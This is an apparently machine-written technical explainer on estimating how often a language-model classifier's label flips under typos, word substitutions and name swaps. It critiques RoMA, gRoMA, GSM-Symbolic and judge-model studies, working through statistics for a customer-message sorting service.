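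A doctor might reasonably keep an unhoused patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. But Omar and colleagues found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the differences, and UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the differences didn't match what doctors would recommend. This is good evidence that the overall pattern is wrong, although the right answer in some individual cases may still depend on housing.

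The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to a sorting service. The cases stated the patient's group outright, while a customer's message might only hint at the customer's group through a name. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also tested three Chinese models on four kinds of clinical task and found that the biases varied with both the model and the task. Qwen, for instance, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients but lower pain medication needs for women. An operator can't assume that an instruction to be fair will solve the problem, since UCSF reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in only 67% of cases.

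A monitor for this kind of bias has to record the direction of each flip. Suppose the company replaces one set of names with another in 10,000 messages, and 300 labels flip, a flip rate of 3%. If 150 messages move to "urgent" and 150 move to "not urgent", the model is unstable but neither set of customers is better off overall. If 20 move to "urgent" and 280 to "not urgent", customers with the second set of names lose a net 260 places in the fast queue.

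Customers also keep the same name from one message to the next, while their typing errors vary. If a certain name always turns a complaint into "not urgent", a customer with that name gets the wrong label every time, however high the average PLR is. The operator should store a flip rate for each name as well as the average. Comparing names that are about equally common also helps, because a tokenizer may split a rare name into more pieces, which could cause a flip that looks like ethnic bias.

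### Names and numbers in word problems

Mathematics problems are convenient for testing swaps because a program can calculate the new correct answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template was filled 50 times, giving 50 sets of 100 questions, which were used to test 25 models. Changing only names affected accuracy less than changing numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy was only negligibly lower than on the original questions, but some smaller models' accuracy fell more. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets.

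Mirzadeh and colleagues took the variation as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, but the spread alone doesn't show that a model is unusually sensitive to names or numbers. With only 100 questions per set, chance would produce a wide spread anyway. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each question, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

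Later open-weight models still lose some accuracy. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, checked and translated the templates into 15 languages and made 20 versions of each. Across 705 model-language combinations, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the swapped versions than on the originals. The loss was 5.5 points in Russian and 1.7 in English, where the margin of error runs from a 0.6-point gain to a 4.0-point loss. High-scoring models lost about as much as low-scoring ones.

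Part of this loss may come from models having seen the original questions in training. If so, an operator wouldn't see that part of the loss in service, because new customer messages are not in the training data. However, the original benchmark is in English, so we'd expect memorization to produce the largest loss in English, and the loss there was the smallest. The margins of error for single languages are too wide to show whether memorization contributed.

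The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* depends on a decision about the expected answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause they considered irrelevant, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never released, so Claude wrote 945 new ones, and the models' scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 (12%) passed. On those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a small real loss could go undetected with so few questions. Claude Opus, as a second judge, passed 36% of the clauses, so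 the judges often disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. But the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection, which suggests that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions.

Results also depend on how the tester picks the swaps. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers most likely to make a model fail, changing one slot at a time and keeping the hardest versions. They used problems from mathematics, finance and engineering, with models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. The search produced performance losses up to five times larger than random swaps did. Good results on random swaps therefore shouldn't reassure an operator whose customers can benefit from finding a weak spot.

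Mondorf and colleagues guided the search by measuring how far each response was from responses to versions that the model had solved. One measure counts the token edits between the two texts, which an operator can do with black-box access. On the school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, it gave a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one 78% of the time. The figure was 80% for a measure that uses the model's internal states and 56% for a measure of the model's confidence, where chance is 50%. This comparison needs long worked answers, so it doesn't work for one-word labels.

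### Scoring one category at a time

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) gives the clearest procedure for scoring each category, extending RoMA from single inputs to whole categories. The tool draws $n$ inputs with the same true label at random from a labeled collection, skips any that the model misclassifies, and uses RoMA to estimate a PLR for each of the others. It then averages the results and estimates how far this average might be from the category's true value.

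The formal definition in *gRoMA* is slightly different from the PLR we have used so far. For a label $l$ and a collection of inputs $I$, the score is

$$\mathrm{pgcr}_{\delta,\epsilon}(N,l,I) = P_{x_1 \in I,\; \|x_1-x_2\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big(|N(x_1)[l]-N(x_2)[l]| < \delta\big),$$

where $N(x)[l]$ is the model's confidence in label $l$. It is the probability that a perturbation changes this confidence by less than $\delta$, which the researchers set to 0.07. A fall from 0.97 to 0.88 counts as a failure even though the label stays the same. With two labels, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a success even though the label flips. An operator who cares about flips should average the ordinary PLR instead.

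Skipping the misclassified inputs can also hide low accuracy. If a model gets half of a category wrong but is very steady on the other half, the category can still score 99%.

Levy and colleagues tested gRoMA on an image classifier with about 800,000 weights and ten categories, using 100 images from each. Cats and ships had the lowest score, 99.52%, and airplanes had the highest, 99.91%. However, all the airplane images showed one type, the Airbus A320-200, so that score doesn't represent airplanes in general. The largest gap between categories is 0.39 percentage points. The researchers call the gaps significant, but they allowed for an error of 5 points, so we can't tell from the scores which category is more robust.

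### How many messages a category needs

The error estimate in gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. If $n$ independent values all lie between $a$ and $b$, then

$$P\big(|\text{sample average} - \text{true average}| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

A PLR lies between 0 and 1, so $b-a=1$. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05, which gives

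$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2t^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

With a margin of $t=0.05$, this is $3.689/0.005 = 737.8$, so the operator needs 738 messages from the category. Smaller margins quickly become expensive:

| Margin, in percentage points | Messages per category |
|---|---|
| 10 | 185 |
| 5 | 738 |
| 2 | 4,612 |
| 1 | 18,445 |

A margin of 5 points is wide for a robust category. If the estimated PLR is 97%, the true flip rate could be from 0% to 8%. Hoeffding's inequality holds however the values are distributed, so the actual error is usually smaller than the margin.

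If the operator only wants the category average, one random variant of each message is enough. Each result is then 1 if the label stays and 0 if it flips, and the same formula applies. The operator sends 738 variants instead of, say, 738,000. More variants per message help the operator find unstable messages.

With 100 images, the formula limits the chance of an error larger than 0.05 to $2e^{-0.5}$, or about 1.21, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. But Levy and colleagues report that this chance was below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for five other categories. They got these figures by replacing the range from 0 to 1 with a much narrower one, five standard deviations either side of the average. This relies on the scores following a normal distribution, but Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no value can cross.

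Suppose 6% of the images in a category have a PLR near zero and the rest are near 100%, so the true average is about 94%. A sample of 100 images has a 0.2% chance of containing none of the near-zero images, roughly 400 times the 0.0005% limit. The sample would then look almost perfectly uniform, and the estimate would be about 6 points too high. A category may well contain no such images, but a sample of 100 can't rule them out with the confidence the paper reports.

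### What the average hides

Suppose 5,000 of our 100,000 daily messages are urgent, with an average PLR of 85%, and the other 95,000 have an average PLR of 99%. The overall figure is

$$0.05 \times 0.85 + 0.95 \times 0.99 = 0.983.$$

A random variant of an urgent message has a 15% chance of landing in the slow queue, even though the overall PLR is high, at 98.3%. If the PLR of urgent messages had fallen from 99% to 85% overnight, the overall PLR would have dropped by only 0.7 points.

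Drawing 738 messages from each category gives every category the same margin of error, and the operator can still calculate the overall score by weighting each category's score by its share of traffic. Taking a larger random sample of all traffic is inefficient, because only about 37 of every 738 messages drawn would be urgent.

Some categories don't have 738 messages. If 20 customers a day report a stolen card, collecting enough reports takes 37 days, and the provider may have changed the model by then. Even with a margin of 10 points, it takes ten days. Making 1,000 variants of each of today's 20 messages would measure those 20 very precisely, but the company would still learn little about how other customers describe a stolen card. The company could add old reports or have staff write new ones, although staff may not write like a customer who has just lost a card.

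Results from small samples can also look more certain than they are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, often greatly understate uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. If the operator tests one variant of each of the 20 reports and none flips, the PLR is 100% and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. But a category with a true PLR of 86% would produce the same result about 5% of the time.

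The operator also has to decide how to sort live messages into categories. gRoMA uses true labels, which a running service doesn't have. Grouping messages by the model's own answer is easy, but it would put our misspelt complaint about the double charge under "not urgent", so the score for urgent messages would leave out some of the messages the model handles worst. Grouping by information from outside the model, such as the customer's language or the topic chosen on the contact form, avoids this problem. It is best to start with a few categories in which a flip would do the most harm, since each category needs its own sample and adds another chance of a false alarm.

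## How can a robustness score be computed from repeated queries?

To compute the simplest robustness score, the operator sends perturbed copies of a message to the model and divides the number of flips by the number of copies. If 3 of 100 copies get a different label, the estimated flip rate is 3% and the estimated PLR is 97%. This method needs only the labels, so it works even when the provider returns no confidence scores.

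Counting flips takes many queries when flips are rare, because most of the copies keep the same label. RoMA uses confidence scores to estimate the rate of flips that are too rare to appear in the sample. This takes fewer queries, but it relies on an assumption about how the scores are distributed that often fails for text.

### Counting flips

A different random set of 100 copies might contain one flip or six, so the estimate needs an interval around it. Suppose the true flip rate is $p$ and the operator draws each copy independently. The probability of exactly $k$ flips in $n$ copies is then

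$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If 3 of 100 copies flip, a 95% interval for the true flip rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the PLR of this message could be anywhere from 91.5% to 99.4%. Three or more flips would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.6%, and three or fewer would be about as rare if it were 8.5%.

Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson interval. A common shortcut, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives −0.3% to 6.3% for the same data, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit that is too low. Hoeffding's inequality, which we used for category averages, gives an interval that is too wide, with a margin of 13.6 points on either side.

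If no copy flips, the operator can look for the highest flip rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 100 copies flips, the flip rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 copies without a flip, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

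These formulas assume independent results, but copies of the same message are not independent evidence about the whole service. Suppose the operator makes 100 copies of each of 100 messages. Three of the messages flip every time and the other 97 never do, which makes 300 flips among 10,000 results. An interval that treats all 10,000 results as independent runs from about 2.7% to 3.4%. But the operator has tested only 100 different messages, so the interval for the service should be based on 3 flips in 100, which gives 0.6% to 8.5%.

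### How RoMA works

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, wanted to calculate a failure probability for neural networks, as manufacturers do for jet engines. They cite aviation guidance that the most serious failures should occur less than once in a billion operating hours. Demonstrating such a rate by counting would take about three billion altered copies of an input with no change in the output, so they rejected counting as infeasible for rare errors.

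Their alternative uses the fact that copies which keep their label still provide information. If the model gives the wrong label a confidence of 0.10 on every copy, it is further from a flip than if it gives 0.45 on every copy, although a count would be zero in both cases. RoMA has five steps:

1. Make $n$ random perturbed copies of the input $x_0$, all within the chosen distance.
2. Send each copy to the model and record the highest confidence it gives to any label other than the original one.
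3. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they don't, reshape them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and test again. If they still don't, return "Fail".
5. Otherwise, fit a bell curve to the values and calculate how much of it lies below a threshold $\delta$. This share is the robustness score.

Levy and Katz call the value in the second step the highest incorrect confidence:

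$$\mathrm{hic}(x) = \max_{i \neq \arg\max N(x_0)} N(x)[i].$$

Our sorting service has only two labels, so the highest incorrect confidence for the complaint about the double charge is the confidence in "not urgent". The confidence in "urgent" was 0.81 for the original, 0.74 for the reworded copy and 0.46 for the misspelt one, so the highest incorrect confidence was 0.19, 0.26 and 0.54. With two labels, every value above a threshold of 0.5 is a flip.

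For the third step, Levy and Katz use the Anderson-Darling test. It compares the share of values below each point with the share that a bell curve predicts, and gives extra weight to differences in the tails. They accept the values as normal if the test returns more than 0.15. This number appears to be the p-value, in which case even data from a perfect bell curve would fail 15% of the time.

A bell curve is fully described by its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures its width. The fifth step therefore needs only the distance from the mean to the threshold, measured in standard deviations:

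$$Z = \frac{\delta - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_{-\infty}^{Z} e^{-t^2/2}\, dt.$$

Levy and Katz demonstrate this on one image, using 10,000 perturbed copies and a classifier called VGG16 with ten labels. The mean was 0.499, the standard deviation was 0.059 and the threshold was 0.6, so

$$Z = \frac{0.6 - 0.499}{0.059} \approx 1.71,$$

which gives a score of about 95.7%. The paper prints 1.741 and 95.91%. Rounding of the mean and standard deviation can't fully explain the difference, since even the most favorable unrounded values would give 1.735. The error is small, but anyone who uses the example to check their own code should know about it.

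This example didn't need extrapolation. A score of 95.7% implies that about 435 of the 10,000 copies had values above the threshold. Counting them would have given the failure rate with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, without assuming that the values follow a bell curve.

### What the threshold leaves out

The image's label flips about half the time, as the numbers behind its score imply, even though that score is 95.7%. The mean highest incorrect confidence is 0.499, so about 49% of the bell curve lies above 0.5. Because the confidence scores of all ten labels add up to one, a wrong label that scores above 0.5 must be the model's answer. At most about 51% of the copies can therefore keep the original label.

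The score is so much higher because Levy and Katz define robustness differently here from the PLR we have used so far:

$$\mathrm{plr}_{\delta,\epsilon}(N, x_0) = P_{x:\,\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big(\arg\max N(x) = \arg\max N(x_0) \;\text{ or }\; c(x) < \delta\big),$$

where $c(x)$ is the model's highest confidence score. A copy with the wrong label counts as a success if the model's confidence in that label is below $\delta$. They reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low, so only confident errors are dangerous.

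A threshold above 0.5 makes sense if someone acts on low-confidence labels. In our sorting service, a message labeled "not urgent" with a confidence of 0.55 goes into the slow queue like any other, so the threshold should be 0.5. If the company instead sent every message with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 to a person, a threshold of 0.6 would be reasonable. RoMA scores computed with different thresholds are not comparable, even for the same model and messages.

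If a service has three or more labels, no fixed confidence threshold separates flips from unchanged answers. With three queues, for example, a wrong label can win with a confidence of only 0.4. The operator could instead subtract the original label's confidence from the highest confidence given to any incorrect label. The difference is positive whenever the label flips, but it can otherwise be negative. Box-Cox accepts only positive numbers, so the operator would need a different transformation.

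### When the scores don't form a bell curve

Most of the images in the tests by Levy and Katz failed the first normality test. Only 1,282 of 10,000 (13%) had normally distributed values. For the others, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation:

$$\mathrm{BoxCox}_\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^\lambda - 1}{\lambda} & \text{if } \lambda \neq 0 \\[1ex] \ln x & \text{if } \lambda = 0 \end{cases}$$

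Software chooses the value of $\lambda$ that brings the data closest to a bell curve. The formula stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, but it keeps the values in the same order. A copy above the threshold therefore stays above it, as long as the same formula is applied to the threshold.

In a second example, $\lambda$ was 0.534, and the transformed values had a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold of 0.6 becomes $(0.6^{0.534} - 1)/0.534 = -0.447$, which is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The paper reports a score of 99.98%, so one or two copies in 10,000 would be confident errors. RoMA could save many queries here, because a sample of 1,000 copies would probably contain no such errors.

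The transformation doesn't always help. RoMA produced a score in 82% of runs in an experiment that varied the size of the perturbation, and in 90.48% of runs in one that compared categories. It failed more often when perturbations were very small or very large. Levy and Katz suspect that very small changes leave the values nearly equal, and that very large ones make every label about equally likely.

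They suggest that an operator who gets a "Fail" can increase the sample size or test other inputs. But a larger sample makes the Anderson-Darling test better at detecting small departures from a bell curve, so the input may well fail again. Testing other inputs leaves the original one without a score, and it biases the average if inputs that fail are less stable than the rest. An operator should therefore report the share of failures next to the average score.

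Passing the test doesn't prove the extrapolation right either, because the test covers only the copies in the sample, while the score describes copies that may be too rare to appear there. Levy and Katz nevertheless write that the test guarantees the soundness of the scores, because it stops RoMA from treating a non-normal distribution as normal.

Suppose 98% of the perturbed copies of a message have an incorrect confidence near 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the other 2%, the perturbation damages the word "tomorrow" and raises the incorrect confidence to about 0.54, so all of these copies flip. A sample of 100 copies has a 13% chance of containing none of these flips. The sampled values would then look normally distributed, with a mean ten standard deviations below the threshold, and RoMA would return a score of practically 100%, although the true PLR is 98%. An operator who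 counted flips in the same sample would also find none, but would know that the flip rate could still be 3%.

This pattern is plausible for text because often only one or two words determine a message's label. A perturbation either changes those words or doesn't, which produces two clusters of scores. If both clusters appear in the sample, Box-Cox can't merge them because it only stretches and compresses the scale, so RoMA will probably return "Fail".

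The category comparison was more convincing. Cats scored 97.11% and trucks 99.39%, so a random perturbation was almost five times as likely to produce a confident error on a cat as on a truck. With roughly 900 images per category and standard deviations of 8.8 and 4.3 points, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is much stronger evidence than the gaps of less than half a point in the later gRoMA study, although the comparison leaves out images for which RoMA returned no score.

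### Checking RoMA against exact results

Comparing RoMA's scores with known correct values would show whether its assumption matters in practice. Levy and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 case study, using Exact Count to compute the correct values. Exact Count divides a network's input space into smaller and smaller regions until it can prove that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The exact PLR is the safe regions' share of the total volume.

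Exact Count finished on six small synthetic networks, and RoMA's scores were at most one percentage point away:

| Network | Exact PLR | RoMA's estimate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 79.12% | 79.24% | +0.12 |
| Model_2_56 | 44.56% | 45.56% | +1.00 |
| Model_2_68 | 31.80% | 32.06% | +0.26 |
| Model_5_09 | 89.40% | 90.36% | +0.96 |
| Model_5_50 | 49.67% | 49.52% | −0.15 |
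| Model_5_95 | 4.65% | 4.59% | −0.06 |

These results show that RoMA works when failures are common, but it was designed for rare ones. Even the most robust network in the table fails on 10.6% of inputs, and counting failures on a few thousand random inputs would be enough to measure that rate. An error of one percentage point matters little when the PLR is 45%, but if the true PLR were 99.5%, the same error could make the 0.5% flip rate look like 1.5% or zero.

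Failures were rarer in the five aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Exact Count couldn't finish analysing. RoMA scored these networks from 97.21% to 99.18%, but there were no Exact Count results to compare with those scores.

The claimed reduction in running time "from hours to minutes" also needs a qualification. On the six networks that Exact Count could finish, it took 3.5 to 62 minutes, while RoMA took about 8 minutes and was slower on two of them. RoMA's advantage is that its running time barely grew with network size, whereas Exact Count reached the 24-hour limit on six larger networks.

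These networks all take numerical inputs rather than language. The numbers can change by any small amount, so a slightly larger change usually produces a slightly different score. Text can't change this gradually, since there is no spelling halfway between "charged" and "chraged". *NLP verification* research often works around this by treating words or sentences as points in an embedding space. *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* explains that the aim is then to guarantee that every point in a region of that space gets the correct label. But only some of those points correspond to actual sentences, so RoMA's accuracy on continuous inputs doesn't show that it would be equally accurate on perturbed messages.

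### Testing a language model

Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. They used two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the one that had performed best and the one from the end of training. Both classified sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, as positive or negative.

The substitute words came from Word2Vec, a widely used embedding. The test covered 1,821 sentences, with up to 1,000 copies of each. The best checkpoint scored 97.18% and the final one 96.60%, meaning that 2.8% and 3.4% of the copies failed.

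The scores followed a normal distribution for 81.60% of the sentences with the best checkpoint and 75.07% with the final one. RoMA's rules don't allow an extrapolated score for the remaining 335 and 454 sentences, respectively. The preprint doesn't explain how the averages treat these sentences. If the averages include only the normal cases, they could be too high. For example, if the other 335 sentences had an average PLR of 80%, the best checkpoint's overall score would be 94.0% instead of 97.2%.

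The checkpoints differ by 0.58 points, and the researchers give no margin of error. They suggest that optimizing a model for performance may also make it more robust, but two checkpoints of one small model are weak evidence for this, especially with such a small difference.

They also calculated a score for each class. The best checkpoint scored higher than the final one in both classes, but it was more robust on negative reviews, while the final checkpoint was more robust on positive ones. The results are charted without exact numbers, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. If the differences are real, further training can change which class is weaker. An operator would then have to measure both classes again after every update, even if one class was clearly weaker in the old model.

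The case study describes RoMA as using the model's second-highest confidence score, but the original method uses the highest score of any incorrect label. The two scores are the same until the answer flips. Suppose the original label was "urgent" and the model labels a copy "not urgent" with a confidence of 0.90. The highest incorrect score is 0.90, which correctly counts as a flip. The second-highest score is 0.10, which wrongly suggests that the answer is far from flipping. With two labels, the second-highest score can never exceed 0.5, so code that follows the case study's description literally would never record a flip.

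The researchers describe their own scores as the percentage of copies for which the model's confidence in the correct label stayed above 0.50. These scores probably don't have this problem, because counting copies doesn't require a bell curve.

### Typing errors and exhaustive testing

For the typo test, Levy and colleagues first made 500 copies of each of 500 sentences, replacing one letter per copy. The confidence scores were far from normally distributed, even after a Box-Cox transformation, so the algorithm in the original RoMA paper would have returned "Fail".

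The researchers calculated scores anyway. Since a sentence has only a limited number of single-letter replacements, they could then test all of them, on all 1,821 sentences, and compare the results:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions | 97.18% | 96.60% |
| Typing errors, sample | 94.44% | 93.94% |
| Typing errors, all replacements | 94.61% | 93.84% |

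The sample's score was within 0.2 points of the exhaustive result for both checkpoints. The researchers see this as a sign that RoMA can be informative even when its assumption fails. But if the score is the share of copies that kept their label, a simpler explanation is that a large random sample usually resembles the population it came from. The agreement then supports estimating the score by counting, but does not test whether a bell curve can predict rare flips.

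Replacing one letter caused almost twice as many failures as replacing words with their neighbors. That fits the earlier evidence on how misspelled words are split into tokens.

An operator can use exhaustive testing too. Our complaint about the double charge has 39 letters, and each has 25 possible replacements, so there are only 975 single-letter errors. Testing all of them gives an exact PLR with no sampling error, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Real customers, however, hit a neighboring key far more often than a distant one. With all 975 answers stored, the operator can correct for this without sending any more queries:

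$$\mathrm{PLR} = \sum_i w_i k_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of customers' errors that are of type $i$, and $k_i$ is 1 if the label stayed the same and 0 if it flipped. The number of combinations grows quickly, though. With two wrong letters there are already more than 460,000 copies to test, so the operator would have to sample again.

### Substitutes that reverse the meaning

The word-substitution scores have another problem, which affects counting and RoMA equally. An embedding can give similar numbers to words with different meanings, as we saw with "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and to antonyms such as "good" and "bad".

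Levy and colleagues set a similarity threshold of 0.65 but don't identify their Word2Vec data in the preprint, so it is unclear whether "good" and "bad" would pass. The similarity usually quoted for these two words in the popular version trained on Google News is about 0.72, which would pass. They describe no filter that would remove antonyms.

This is a particular problem in sentiment tests. If the program changes "a good film" to "a bad film", a competent model should change its answer from positive to negative, but the test counts this as a failure. If 2% of the copies had their meaning reversed in this way and the model correctly changed its answer for all of them, the best checkpoint's real flip rate would be about 0.8% instead of 2.8%. A model that ignored the words "good" and "bad" would get a better robustness score even though it classified sentiment less accurately.

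Synonym lists have a milder version of this problem. An example in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023) turns "playful romantic comedy" into "naughty romantic comedy".

Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because a pair of antonyms can be more similar in Word2Vec than a pair of synonyms. A dictionary of antonyms would catch "good" and "bad" but miss pairs such as "today" and "next week", which matter more to a sorting service. The company could have staff label a random sample of the copies that flipped. If their label matches the model's new label in 30 of 100 cases, about 30% of the apparent failures are correct answers. Only the flipped copies lower the score, and checking them takes much less work than checking every copy.

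### Whether this is a runtime monitor

The preprint's title describes RoMA as a measurement framework. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2026) make a stronger claim in the peer-reviewed version, retitled *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, which they presented at the Runtime Verification conference in Graz in September 2025. Their case study examines RoMA's feasibility as an "online runtime robustness monitor", and they conclude in the abstract that the results demonstrate its "effectiveness for robustness monitoring in operational LLM deployments".

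The experiments in the preprint don't support that conclusion. The comparison with exact results used no language model, and the tests on BERT used benchmark sentences that the researchers had chosen in advance. They ran the model on their own hardware, with no live traffic and no provider that might change the model or limit queries. They also didn't test whether the score would reveal that a deployed model had become less robust. The published abstract lists the same accuracy comparison and three areas of testing.

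BERT is also a poor stand-in for a rented chat model. It is far smaller, and these versions were trained to sort text into two classes, so they always return a confidence score for each class. Many current commercial models don't return these scores, so counting works on them but RoMA doesn't.

The case study shows that an operator can measure a classifier's robustness by sending it perturbed text and reading the outputs. The same checkpoint scored higher with both word substitutions and typing errors, which is some evidence that the score reflects a real property of the model. An offline test like this could become one part of a monitor. The abstract's description of RoMA as a "potentially scalable alternative" to formal verification is closer to what the evidence supports.

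### When extrapolation is worth it

The benefit of RoMA's assumption depends on how rare the flips are. The table below compares the two methods for a sample of 1,000 copies of one message. The third column assumes the confidence scores follow a perfect bell curve, so the margin of error for $Z$ is approximately $1.96\sqrt{(1 + Z^2/2)/n}$.

| True flip rate | 95% interval from a typical count | 95% interval from a bell curve |
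|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% (50 flips) | 4.1% to 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% (1 flip) | 0.06% to 0.16% |
| 0.01% | 0% to 0.3% (no flips) | 0.005% to 0.02% |

At a flip rate of 5%, extrapolating from a bell curve makes the interval only slightly narrower than counting flips does, which is hardly worth the risk that the bell curve is the wrong assumption. At a rate of 0.01%, counting can only show that the rate is below about 0.3%, while extrapolation estimates it to within a factor of about two in either direction. But the assumption also matters most at such low rates, because the sample contains no flips that could reveal a mistake.

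For our sorting service, counting flips will usually work better than extrapolating. To estimate the flip rate of the whole service, the company can send one perturbed copy of each of 10,000 randomly chosen messages. If 300 of them flip, the rate is between about 2.7% and 3.4%, which is precise enough for most decisions. Extrapolation makes more sense for a single type of message where even a rare flip would be serious, such as a report of an insulin overdose, but only if the provider returns confidence scores.

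An operator who wants to extrapolate can test the bell-curve assumption on their own messages. Suppose RoMA predicts a flip rate of 0.1% for each of 1,000 messages. Sending ten new copies of each message takes 10,000 queries and should produce about ten flips. If 60 copies flip, the bell curve badly underestimates the risk, even if every message passed the Anderson-Darling test. This check can't confirm the prediction for any single message, but it takes far fewer queries than measuring each message's flip rate separately.

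Confidence scores are useful even when they don't form a bell curve. If the average confidence in "urgent" for copies of a message falls from 0.90 to 0.60 after an update, the message is probably closer to a flip, even if none of the copies has flipped yet. The operator can then run more queries on that message and count the flips directly.

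## How can changes in free-text answers be told apart from the model's own randomness?

Suppose the company in our example also has the model draft a reply to each complaint. For the double charge, the model writes "We will refund the second payment within two days", and for a reworded copy, it writes "You'll have your money back in 48 hours". The drafts share no words, but they commit the company to the same thing. Operators therefore need a rule for deciding when two answers agree before they can count flips in free text.

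Operators also need to know how often the answers would differ if nobody had changed the message. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so an operator who compares only two answers can't tell whether a difference comes from the edit or from random sampling.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

The simplest rule is exact match, which compares two texts character by character. It works for one-word labels, but it would count the two refund drafts as a flip.

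Another option is to have the model put its conclusion in a fixed place and compare only the conclusions. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), models solve mathematics problems and write the result after a marker, so a program can find it. Our operator could ask for a last line that reads "Refund: yes" or "Refund: no". However, if two drafts both end in "Refund: yes", this comparison would miss a difference elsewhere, such as a refund promised in thirty days instead of two.

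Mutual entailment tests whether two answers mean the same thing. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two answers agree if each entails the other. A smaller model trained to detect entailment can apply this test. The test is too strict when one answer is more detailed than the other. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a model wrote that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in some runs and in "New York City" in others. Queens is part of New York City, so the first answer entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first. Mutual entailment would therefore report a disagreement between two correct answers.

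The operator can also compare the embeddings of the two answers, which gives a degree of agreement instead of a yes or no. As with perturbed questions, similarity can be high despite a small change that matters. For example, "We will refund $30" and "We will refund $300" would probably have very similar embeddings.

The most flexible option is a judge model, a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. The operator can instruct it to compare amounts and deadlines and to ignore tone. It might still treat "we can refund you" and "we will refund you" as equivalent, although only the second is a commitment. Its verdict can also depend on irrelevant details, such as which answer comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

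### How reliable judge models are

A judge is a language model, so rewording its instructions can change its answers too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received the same item with two wordings of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also with the instructions repeated unchanged. The table shows how much lower agreement was between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

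| Judge's task | Agreement lost to rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Judges from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers didn't count them as independent evidence. After this adjustment, only the losses for coherence and correctness were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss they consider meaningful. The coherence loss shrank to 7.4 points when they reduced the five-point ratings to "high" and "low", so much of it came from the scale. An operator should therefore ask a judge for a yes-or-no answer instead of a similarity rating. The choice of judge also matters, since the loss on factual statements ranged from about 1 to 14 points across judges.

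In a monitor, the judge's instruction stays fixed while the answers it reads vary. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested how four judges handle such variation by paraphrasing and reformatting the answers they had to grade. The lowest score in the paraphrase test was 40% agreement with the expected grade, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on student essays graded from 1 to 6. That is only 4 essays out of 10, so the true figure could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A judge that gave both versions of an answer the same wrong grade would also fail this test, even though its grading was consistent. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes such as blank lines and extra spaces did more harm than paraphrasing.

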